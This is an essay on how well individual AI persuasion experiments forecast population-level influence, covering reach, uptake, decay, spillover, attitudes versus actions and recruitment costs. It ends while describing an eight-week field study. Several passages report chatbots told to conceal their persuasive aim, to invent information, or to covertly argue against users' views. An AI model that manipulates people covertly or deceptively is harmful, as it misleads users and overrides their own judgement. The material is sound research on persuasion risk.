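# Why individual persuasion tests may mispredict population-level AI influence

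## What a persuasion test measures and what a forecast for society needs

AI persuasion occurs when words from an AI system change what a person thinks or does. It became a public concern with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because one model can converse fluently on almost any subject with millions of people at once. University researchers, AI companies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute try to gauge the danger with persuasion tests. These experiments measure how much an AI message or chatbot changes an individual's attitude or behaviour, compared with a control group. But the concern behind them is usually population-level influence, which is the change AI causes in the opinions or behaviour of a whole society, including through people who never used the AI. Whether a test result can forecast that change depends on what the experiment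 measures and on what happens to a message outside it.

### The standard test

Recent tests mostly follow one pattern, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) applied to almost 77,000 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants read statements of a political opinion and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to a treatment group or a control group. Each person in the treatment group has a text conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The control group gets no persuasion. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. Both groups then rate the same statements again.

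The result is the treatment effect, which is the average difference in outcome between people randomly given the persuasive contact and people given the control. Suppose both groups start at an average rating of 50, and the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group at 52. The effect is 10 percentage points rather than 12, because the control group rose by two points without the persuasive contact, perhaps from having to think about the question twice. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because the two groups differ only by chance before the conversation, so the control group's final average estimates what the treatment group's would have been without it.

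An average effect of 10 points on this scale doesn't show how many people would change their vote. Everyone may have shifted by 10 points, or one person in ten may have swung from complete rejection to complete agreement while the rest stayed put, and these would have very different effects on an election. Some tests avoid this ambiguity by counting actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recorded whether participants signed a real petition, so an effect of one percentage point means one more signature per hundred people.

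All of these designs observe a change in the participant, but some company evaluations have used weaker evidence. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' opinions of how persuasive a text seemed, because perceived and actual persuasiveness rarely correlate.

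A persuasion test's result also depends on its control group. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, compares the choice of control group to that in a drug trial, where the same drug can look good against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. Using a neutral chat as the control assumes that nobody would otherwise have tried to persuade the person. If a campaign would have sent that person a written appeal anyway, the chatbot adds only its advantage over the appeal. For one model in the *Levers* experiments, that advantage was about 3 points.

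### An effect on people who had the conversation

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Chen and colleagues point out that research on AI has concentrated on acceptance. Political campaigns spend much of their money getting people to pay attention, a problem that laboratory studies remove by design.

Persuasion tests deliberately select people who are likely to take part in the conversation. Participants are typically members of an online panel who have agreed to take a survey for pay. In the *Levers* experiments, they had to pass a short writing test to take part and stay for at least two turns to be paid. In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who dropped out before the treatment began or who failed an automated check on whether they were engaging.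 These rules are sensible for learning what a conversation does, but they mean that the treatment effect is the average change among people of this kind, given that the conversation takes place. It doesn't measure how many people would start such a conversation at home, unpaid, with something else to do.

Results also depend on who is tested. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, notes that earlier work focused mainly on public policy and on people in the US and the UK. A forecast for another country, or for advice about money or health, needs more evidence even about what happens within the conversation.

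### From one conversation to a whole society

A forecast has to put back what the experiment took out. As a first approximation, the average change across a whole population is

$$\Delta = r \times u \times e \times d + s - o$$

Here *r* is exposure, the share of the population that the message reaches, and *u* is uptake, the share of those people who read on, reply or hold a conversation. The effect per conversation is *e*, and *d* is the share of that effect that remains on the date that matters, such as polling day. Spillover, *s*, is the effect that persuading one person has on others who had no contact with the AI. The last term, *o*, is what opposing persuasion cancels.

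In an invented example, a campaign's chatbot reaches 30 per cent of adults. One in ten of them talks to it, the conversation moves them by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the effect survives until the vote. Leaving *s* and *o* aside, the product is 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.12 points. An equally persuasive assistant that people already use might reach 60 per cent of adults, half of whom discuss the issue with it. The product is then 1.2 points, although a persuasion test would measure 10 points in both cases.

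| Term | In a society | In a standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (*r*) | Depends on budgets, platforms and habits | 100 per cent, because the researchers supply the chatbot |
| Uptake (*u*) | People can ignore the message | 100 per cent of the people in the analysis |
| Effect per conversation (*e*) | Varies with who talks and what the conversation replaces | Measured |
| Share that lasts (*d*) | Shrinks with time | Unknown unless researchers survey the same people again |
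| Spillover (*s*) | Friends and relatives hear about it | Zero |
| Opposing persuasion (*o*) | Rivals reply | Zero |

The basic test therefore measures only one of the six terms. A follow-up survey can add a second, the share of the effect that lasts, but that share depends heavily on when the survey takes place. In the *Levers* experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

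The formula multiplies averages, which works only if *e* is the average effect among people who would choose to have the conversation, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than a paid panel. It also counts only one conversation per person. If someone consults a chatbot every week, their views might shift further each time or shift once and then stop, and a single-session experiment can't show which.

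Because the first four terms multiply, the terms that vary most between cases affect the outcome most. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that exposure is the most variable term for digital content. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect exposure to political content to stay low, with most people still consuming little political news however widely they use AI. This prediction would fail if political content began to reach people through assistants they open for other reasons.

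The total effect is harder to predict when AI is used to persuade people in opposite directions. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, raise the possibility that AI-written content for the two sides of an argument cancels out. This would require both sides to have similar reach and similarly capable systems. That balance is missing when a government controls the main channels or a company decides which positions its model will argue for.

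### When one person's treatment changes another person's answer

Spillover needs more explanation than the other terms because experiments ordinarily assume it is zero. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption, or the stable unit treatment value assumption. It holds when each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) writes the outcome of person *i* as $y_i(z_i; \mathbf{z}_{-i})$, where $z_i$ indicates whether *i* gets the treatment and $\mathbf{z}_{-i}$ indicates who else does. Without interference, changing $\mathbf{z}_{-i}$ does not change $y_i$.

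This assumption is fair in a persuasion test. The participants are mostly strangers in different towns who answer a survey alone, often within the hour, so they have little chance to influence one another before the second rating. The test therefore gives a sound estimate of *e*.

Social life routinely violates the assumption that treating one person doesn't affect others. Aronow and colleagues use the example of a voter who hears a persuasive appeal and then says something different to friends, which changes what the friends do. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains that on a social media platform, people in the treatment group share what they see with people in the control group. This can distort the measurement. If a chatbot moves its users by 10 points, and their friends in the control group move by 4 after talking to them, the experimenter subtracts and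 reports an effect of 6. The estimate falls even though the chatbot's total influence has grown to include the friends.

Spillover can also be negative. Aronow and colleagues describe an experiment by Haushofer and Shapiro in Kenya, in which half the households in randomly chosen villages received cash. Three years later, those households consumed $235 a month and their neighbours without a grant $188. The average across both groups was $211, compared with $217 in villages with no grants. Comparing neighbours therefore overstates the gain, because part of the difference came from losses among those who got nothing. Something similar could happen with opinions if a new convert argues so hard that the rest of the family becomes more opposed.

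The Kenyan case shows what happens when half a village receives money, which may be a poor guide to what happens when everyone does. Similarly, the effect of every adult in a country having a persuasive AI adviser need not equal the effect of one person having one, multiplied by the number of adults.

The amount of spillover depends on the social network, meaning the people in a population and the links between them. Spillover is called contagion when one person's new opinion changes the opinion of a contact, someone they are linked to. Spillover can also happen in other ways, such as when someone forwards a chatbot's argument without believing it. Contagion matters most for forecasting because it can continue past the first contact. If friends of friends go on to persuade others, *s* depends on how many people the AI first persuaded and how they are connected, and it can exceed the direct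 effect. If people change their minds only after hearing from several contacts, the same initial success may not spread further.

### Getting the size wrong and getting the order wrong

A persuasion test can lead a forecaster to overestimate or underestimate the effect on society. Treating the 10 points from the campaign chatbot above as a national swing would overestimate its effect by a factor of more than 80. For an underestimate, suppose an everyday assistant leans slightly to one side and moves people by one point in a test, so the evaluator judges it harmless. If half the population uses it for years and its effect on them builds up to 4 points, average opinion across the population moves by 2 points, double the test result, even without counting users' influence on other people.

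Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect measured when survey participants are required to watch a video advertisement would remain when people encounter such advertisements in real life. The median answer was about 14 per cent, but individual answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, so expert judgement currently does little to narrow down the figure.

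The other mistake is in ranking models or messages. Suppose model A's long, dense replies move the people who read them by 12 points, but only 2 per cent of those it reaches stay to read them. Model B is chattier and moves its readers by 6 points, but 8 per cent stay. The test ranks A first, even though B produces twice as much total change when both reach the same number of people.

A persuasion test can misjudge the size of AI's influence without misranking the models, and vice versa. If every model lost nine tenths of its effect outside the laboratory, all the measured sizes would be wrong but the ranking would still be correct. The ranking breaks only when exposure, uptake or another factor differs between whatever is being compared. A regulator who asks whether AI could swing an election needs to know the size of the effect, but a developer deciding which of two models needs stricter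 safeguards can often manage with the ranking, and might reasonably use a test whose absolute numbers it distrusts.

Even within an experiment, the ranking of messages can depend on which outcome is measured. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how far a version of the chatbot moved attitudes and how many signatures it gained (r = 0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other). The studies compared only 15 and 8 versions, so they can't rule out a moderate correlation. Still, in the second study, the prompt that moved attitudes most, which told the chatbot to supply plenty of facts about the issue, came last of eight on signatures.

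## How far AI moves the people it talks to in one-on-one experiments

A conversation of about ten minutes with a recent chatbot moves the average participant's view on a policy question by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The shift is closer to 2 or 3 points when the question is which of two presidential candidates to choose. Because participants were randomly assigned, the conversations almost certainly caused these changes. Forecasters also need to know why the changes are so large, since a cause that exists only in a paid survey will be absent elsewhere.

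### What raises the effect and what it costs in accuracy

The *Levers* experiments remain the largest of their kind. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and collected more than 91,000 conversations. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants needed only two turns to be paid. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made a chatbot persuasive.

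Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Changes to post-training, the later stages of training, made a difference of 3.5 points between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size. In their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Using information about the individual user, the subject of much worry about "microtargeting", added only 0.4 points.

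The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to recast the issue in moral terms did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims using a model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and found 81 per cent accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were 78 per cent accurate with other prompts but 62 per cent accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt. The false claims were probably a by-product of the models making so many claims, not the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness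 did not rise. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who start out disagreeing, with almost 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

These errors don't lower a chatbot's score in a persuasion test, because the participant gives the second rating before anyone can contradict the chatbot. In a campaign, journalists and opponents would challenge a chatbot that got three claims in ten wrong. A less persuasive but more accurate model might then do better over several weeks, reversing the ranking from the test.

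### Candidates, ballot measures and advertisements

Most people have settled views about presidential candidates, so changing those views is a harder test for AI than changing opinions about an unfamiliar policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement achieves, and people who initially opposed the candidate moved most. The team ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect exceeded 10 points, and later ran others in Canada and Poland around the 2025 national elections. A forecaster who applied the Massachusetts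 figure to a presidential race would overestimate the effect on each person several times over, and would still need to estimate how many voters the chatbot reaches.

The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Other researchers hid this. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, told the chatbots in the petition experiments not to reveal their aim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, measured how much such knowledge matters. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they showed some participants, chosen at random, a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut persuasion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue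 for made no detectable difference.

An effect measured on unsuspecting participants could be about twice what the same chatbot would achieve with a public that expects it to try to persuade them. But if people regard their everyday assistant as neutral, an experiment that warns participants about the persuasion will underestimate the assistant's influence.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, chatbots raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points and a 30- to 60-second video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for chatbots and 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison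 is weaker because a technical fault blanked the video, so the researchers took the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

These numbers look larger than those from the *Levers* experiments partly because they measure how many people crossed into support rather than average movement along a scale. They also compare unequal amounts of attention, since the video took under a minute, while the typical conversation lasted seven turns and the chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

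When Chen and colleagues averaged over two prompts, the order of the models was fairly stable. Anthropic's Claude came first in both experiments and xAI's Grok generally came last, with OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini in between. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank models with persuasion tests, but the order changed with the prompt. With a plain instruction to persuade, GPT-5 came first at 20.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17.4. With the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Levers* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 came last at 11.0. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-4.1 also did worse with that prompt in the first experiment. A campaign would presumably look for the prompt that suits its model, and when each model is given its better prompt, Claude no longer leads GPT-5.

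### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven early studies, available by May 2025, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. But seven of its 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five used models from the GPT-3 generation.

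The 2026 contest between AI and human experts gave a much clearer result. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to argue for positions on ten UK policy issues and offered most groups prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Persuader | Preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat |
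|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 8 further hours with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | A prompt to supply information | About 14 points |

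None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

Coaching could not make the debaters write as quickly or as much as the AI, which wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the chatbots wait about 92 seconds and keep their messages to human length, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for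 the number of claims, the researchers found no clear remaining difference between AI and people.

The handicap changed speed and length together, so it can't show that claims alone caused the effect. There is also some contrary evidence. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 of their conversations for ten tactics, and found that prominent sources and numbers had almost no relation to attitude change, while calls to action had the strongest relation. Lin's team had found the opposite on both counts. These are all correlations within conversations, and the chatbot may choose its tactics according to how receptive the person already seems. The experiment on speed and length is stronger evidence because the researchers imposed the change.

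If AI leads because it writes more, its effect depends on how much people are willing to read. Participants in this contest spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation. In a text message or a comment thread, where people rarely read 294 words at a time, the same AI might do no better than a well-prepared debater, which would still make it about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person.

### How long the change lasts

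Effects fade at very different rates. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot playing a typical Republican. Immediately afterwards, their feelings towards Republicans were 0.46 standard deviations warmer than those of Democrats who had chatted about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Shifts in policy opinions last longer, with about 40 per cent of the effect in the *Levers* experiments remaining after a month. Lin's team found that about a third of the shift between candidates remained after the same period. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that was no smaller after two weeks than at first, but only about 50 people took part.

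The longest follow-up was in the contest with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues followed 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policy issues, for a median of ten months. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5.

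Together with the one-month results, this suggests that the loss slows down. If an effect lost 60 per cent of its size every month, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but about 14 per cent of the measured effect remained. A steep drop in the first month followed by losses of around 10 per cent a month would fit both results. This curve combines experiments with different models and issues, so it is only a rough guide. A forecaster who extended the first month's rate would wrongly conclude that conversations held well before an election have almost no effect by polling day, while ignoring decay would overestimate their effect about sevenfold after ten months.

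Repeated conversations might make up for the loss. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate, using partisan news rather than AI. They gave Americans an article about legalising marijuana from Fox News or MSNBC, or one about grocery shopping, and repeated the exercise a week later. Some effects of a single article were still detectable after a week. But people who read the same outlet's articles in both weeks did not differ reliably from those who read one only in the second week.

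This is very weak evidence against accumulation. The study split 1,194 people among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each. The confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from minus 4.6 to plus 5.9 times the effect of one, which is too wide to show whether effects accumulate. Baum and colleagues calculate that even if the second Fox article added as much as the first, a reliable test would need about 11,000 people in the simplest design and 33,000 in the full one. They conclude that most researchers could not feasibly answer the question.

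An experiment of that size may be feasible for AI. The *Levers* experiments had more than twice the larger of those sample sizes. The required sample also falls with the square of the effect, so testing a conversation three times as persuasive as a news article would take only a ninth as many people. Researchers have begun to collect data over several sessions. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns that includes a measure of persuasion after each session. Until someone runs a large randomised comparison of one conversation with many, forecasters have no good way to decide whether to count a year of weekly chats as one dose or fifty.

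### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

Decay matters less when people act immediately, because a signature still counts a month later even if the signer no longer holds the opinion that prompted it.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments in which AI models talked to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as signing only if they opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The conversations, which averaged seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

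But these gains were almost uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. The correlation was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across the second's eight strategies. The facts-and-evidence strategy changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others increased signing by 23.7 points, and one that helped people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2.

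Suppose a company measures how much several versions of a model change people's attitudes, then puts its strongest safeguards on the version that changes them most. If effects on attitudes don't predict effects on behaviour, the company could just as well have chosen a version at random. Some strategies in the second experiment produced no significant change in attitudes, yet every one of them raised signing by at least 16 points, so an evaluator who measured only attitudes would have judged them harmless.

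The mismatch may arise because winning over opponents and getting sympathisers to act are different tasks, which campaigns have long treated separately. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Groups that reported learning more from the conversation also tended to show larger attitude changes (r = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but learning did not predict signing.

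With so few groups, however, the true correlation is very uncertain. The standard calculation gives a range of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the result of 0.05 from 15 groups, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the result of 0.18 from eight. Pooling the two still leaves a range of −0.37 to 0.51. Noise also pulls the estimates towards zero. The test for differences in signing among the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7 on average, so roughly a third of the spread was probably noise. A near-perfect correlation looks unlikely, but a moderate one is possible, and attitude tests would then be a poor but not useless guide to the ranking.

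The finding about facts and evidence is better supported because it rests on a direct comparison between large groups. In both experiments, this strategy was clearly better at changing attitudes but no better at getting people to sign. Someone who used the worst of the eight strategies instead of the best would have lost only about a third of the extra signatures.

Broader comparisons, such as AI against human persuaders, seem to hold up better when the measure changes from attitudes to behavior. In the last experiment of the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. AI had also beaten canvassers from the same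 firm by 5.9 points on policy attitudes, so in this case it did better on both measures.

This doesn't contradict the petition result. AI and the canvassers can rank the same way on two measures even when a dozen similar prompts do not, because the gap between AI and the canvassers was large and the gaps between prompts were small. The researchers also used a different version of the AI's instructions for the donation task, telling it to explain what a donation would achieve, because this kind of information had worked well for petitions. They showed that AI can beat professionals at both tasks, but not that a single version of the AI would. When they offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found that donations showed no remaining effect of either AI or the canvassers.

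*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, counted how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so reading a model's conversations is no substitute for measuring their effects.

### Who takes part

Most of these paid participants came from one online platform, Prolific. Within that group, the experiments give good evidence about cause and about which of two persuaders does better, and they measure the size of an effect well for people who give the conversation their attention. The result about which persuader does better probably carries over to other people better than the effect size does. In the contest with human experts, AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups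 examined, although it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue, and it held in participants' first sessions, before they had any practice at being persuaded.

All of those subgroups consisted of people who had signed up for studies. The Google DeepMind team recruited 10,101 people across the US, the UK and India for conversations about public policy, finance and health, and found significant differences between countries and between subjects. The human persuaders in the contest were strangers to the participants. A friend or a family doctor might do much better against AI than a champion debater.

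Payment also brings people into conversations they would otherwise avoid. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance by asking American partisans to choose between a three-minute chat about immigration with a member of the other party and a period spent reflecting on their own death. Participants found the chat as unpleasant as nearly ten minutes of reflection when the other party's representative was human, and still as unpleasant as five minutes when it was a chatbot.

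## Field experiments and cost studies of who enters the conversation

Zaller divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. People who sign up for a paid study have in effect taken the first step before researchers measure the second. A campaign or a foreign government has to bring about both, and people can avoid the first by scrolling past. Few researchers have studied this first step with AI, but they have found that accounting for it can reduce the expected effect by a factor of ten or more. In one case, it also changes which method of persuasion looks better.

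### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach varies far more than persuasiveness, and the contest between AI and human experts fits this argument. AI moved people about three times as far as untrained panel members did. That gap is big for persuasion research but small next to the hundredfold difference between a post with 500 views and one with 50,000.

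Political advertising offers unusually complete data on how much persuasiveness varies. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed all 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive was complete, disappointing results were not left out. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but useful amounts, and common theories about what makes an advertisement work were poor at predicting which would do best. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing helps, but mainly for rich campaigns, because a slightly better advertisement is worth little until someone pays to show it to many people. A slightly better chatbot is presumably also worth little until someone pays to put it in front of many people.

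Messages that reach more people can also be less persuasive per viewer. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, found that video advertisements with a million more views were on average 10 per cent less persuasive per viewer. The result held after Tucker excluded people who had already seen the advertisement, so boredom with a familiar advertisement did not explain it. The extra views more than made up for the lower persuasiveness until somewhere between 3 and 4 million views, a level that few advertisements reached. Below that level, a persuasion test could rank a widely shared advertisement under a rival that persuades fewer people in total. These were product advertisements from before 2012, so the exact figures are no guide to AI.

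### The price of a persuaded voter

In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of both of Zaller's steps. They began with acceptance, randomly assigning 5,198 people on Prolific to one of four groups in December 2024. One group watched an unrelated video, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The other two groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy as an AI in one group and as "Nicole", a teacher in El Paso, in the other.

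The chatbots moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Posing as Nicole did not change the effect.

A second experiment, with 5,267 people, used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. On tuition fees, the chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 19.1. The chatbot also had the larger effect when arguing against a higher minimum wage, at 12.5 points compared with 9.7. The advertisement had the larger effect on whether transgender people should be able to use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, at 9.8 points compared with 6.0. Averaged over the issues, the two were about equally persuasive on this measure, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale.

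Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models beat advertisements in such tests, but this may be partly because the chatbot wrote more. The 2025 prompts told it to keep each reply under 60 words, and it wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation. In the 2026 tests it wrote more than 600.

The researchers then tried to get people into a conversation in the first place, and worked out what each persuaded voter would cost:

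$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost per conversation}}{\text{effect per conversation}}$$

They used an effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what remained after five weeks in the first experiment. A "persuaded voter" here means one more supporter of the tuition policy, which is not the same as one changed ballot.

| How people reached the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
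|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participation through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Most people dropped out at each stage. The advertisement that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. When the researchers offered a $1 gift card, 248 people took the survey, but 59 per cent of them never typed anything. The team sent 168 gift cards, although only 102 people had typed anything, so at least 66 people received one without using the chatbot.

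Only 73 of these conversations count if each must include at least two statements from the user. By that standard, the cost per persuaded voter for the paid advertisement rises from $53 to about $73, and the payment appears to have yielded very little.

The paid advertisement appeared in front of 8,253 people, so uptake by this stricter standard was 0.9 per cent. The average effect per person reached is then

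$$\frac{73}{8253} \times 5 \approx 0.04 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is less than a hundredth of the effect per conversation. It is still an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that people recruited through Meta were as persuadable as the paid participants from Prolific. Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that the Prolific participants were more willing to engage.

Scaling up is also hard. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, and talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield around 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. The researchers suspect that a campaign would do worse, since people tend to respond more readily to a university.

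### Why the comparison with advertising reverses

In the study's main comparison, chatbots look cheaper than YouTube video advertisements, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter against $100. Chen and colleagues calculated the $100 from a price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign practitioners reported from the 2024 election, and an assumption that the advertisement keeps just 1 per cent of its survey effect when people see it in real life. They chose 1 per cent, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, because field experiments often find tiny effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion.

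They applied no such discount to the chatbot, which keeps 100 per cent of its survey effect. The comparison therefore divides the advertisement's effect by a hundred and leaves the chatbot's alone. Changing that one assumption changes the answer:

| Share of the survey effect that an advertisement keeps | Cost per persuaded voter at $50 per 1,000 views | At Google's price of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 |
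|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (lowest expert) | $100 | $5 to $16 |
| 14 per cent (median expert) | $7 | $0.39 to $1.16 |
| 60 per cent (highest expert) | $1.67 | $0.09 to $0.27 |

At the experts' median estimate, advertisements cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than any way of recruiting people to the chatbot. Even at the $50 price, advertisements are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot route once they keep a little over 2 per cent of their survey effect. At Google's price, they are cheaper even on the most pessimistic assumption.

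The chatbot probably deserves a smaller discount than the advertisement, because somebody who has replied twice is presumably paying attention, while somebody shown an unskippable advertisement may not be watching. But even with no discount on the chatbot, its median cost is higher than the advertisement's. A better model that doubled the effect of each conversation would lower the cost to between $24 and $37, which is still more than three times $7.

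The paper presents the 5-point figure as the effect on the tuition question, but the supplementary tables list that effect as 6.9 points after five weeks. Five is close to the average effect across the three related questions the researchers asked. Using 6.9 would lower all the costs by about a quarter and would not change the comparison.

The chatbot and the advertisement scored equally in the survey experiments, but on the median expert's assumption, the advertisement has about 16 times the effect per person reached (0.7 points against 0.04). The experiments therefore gave the wrong ranking, entirely because of differences in uptake. The ranking could reverse if getting people to talk to a chatbot became much easier. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections were already experimenting with AI that converses by text message, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

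### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Recruitment costs nothing when people already use the chatbot. A company that wanted to change its users' opinions quietly would seem to have no trouble getting its message to them, since they return on their own and have no reason to be on guard.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

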